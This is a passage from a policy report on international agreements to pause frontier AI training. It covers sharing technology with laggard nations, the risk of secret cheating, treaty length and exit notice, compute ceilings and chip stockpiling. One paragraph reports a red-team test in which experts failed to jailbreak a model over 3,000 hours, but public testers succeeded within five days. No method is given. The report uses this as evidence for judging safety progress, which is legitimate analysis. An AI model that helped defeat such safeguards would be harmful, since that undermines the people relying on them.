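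The leader could keep the weights at home and give the laggard access over the internet. That would spread much less knowledge, but it might weaken the bargain. In the model, sharing technology can succeed where cash payments fail because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. A country that only has remote access falls further behind each year and has good reason to expect the leader to cut it off eventually.

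A laggard might also take the shared technology and continue its own research in secret. Stafford and Trager modelled this and found that a deal can survive if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough to deter the laggard. Otherwise the leader expects cheating and refuses to share. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, but nobody knows how to convert that into the model's units, or whether both countries would agree to a deal at that gap.

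### Time limits and conditions for ending a halt

Companies and investors can tolerate a ban more easily if they know when it ends. Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions for raising the ceiling on computation. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

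Finke borrows this design from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they accepted binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone loss. The restrictions start at once, and governments postpone only the terms for lifting them. An open-ended halt is not necessarily more durable. Carter's indefinite deferral of nuclear fuel reprocessing, for example, lasted less than five years.

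While the agreement lasts, it allows the same commercial activity as any other ceiling on computation, but companies' total losses differ. Under the earlier delay formula, with a 4% discount rate, a five-year wait reduces the present value of future AI by 18%, and a seven-year wait reduces it by 24%.

Finke's ceiling does not restrict research into better methods, so the length of the agreement affects safety too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would still fall short of Grok 4 after five years. At the sixtyfold rate, it would overtake Grok 4 in about 18 months, long before the new organisation had to report.

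Choosing the conditions for relaxing a halt is harder than choosing the date. Finke considers making relaxation depend on an absence of AI accidents, which is easy to check. But somebody who wanted to keep the halt could cause an accident, and a good record with permitted models would be weak evidence about the forbidden ones. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger but is harder to measure. Finke describes one test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

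Finke chose four months' notice to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. But a member that wanted to break out would already have data centres full of chips running existing models, so it could begin a forbidden run on the day its notice expired. To slow such a breakout, Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China cap the production of new chips, which would take more business away from chip makers.

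A fixed end date also creates a risk of stockpiling. If developers expected the agreement to lapse, they could save up chips, data and untested methods, and start much larger runs as soon as it did. Finke would prefer to raise the ceiling gradually, but that requires the members to agree on conditions. If they can't and they let the treaty lapse, the whole limit ends at once.
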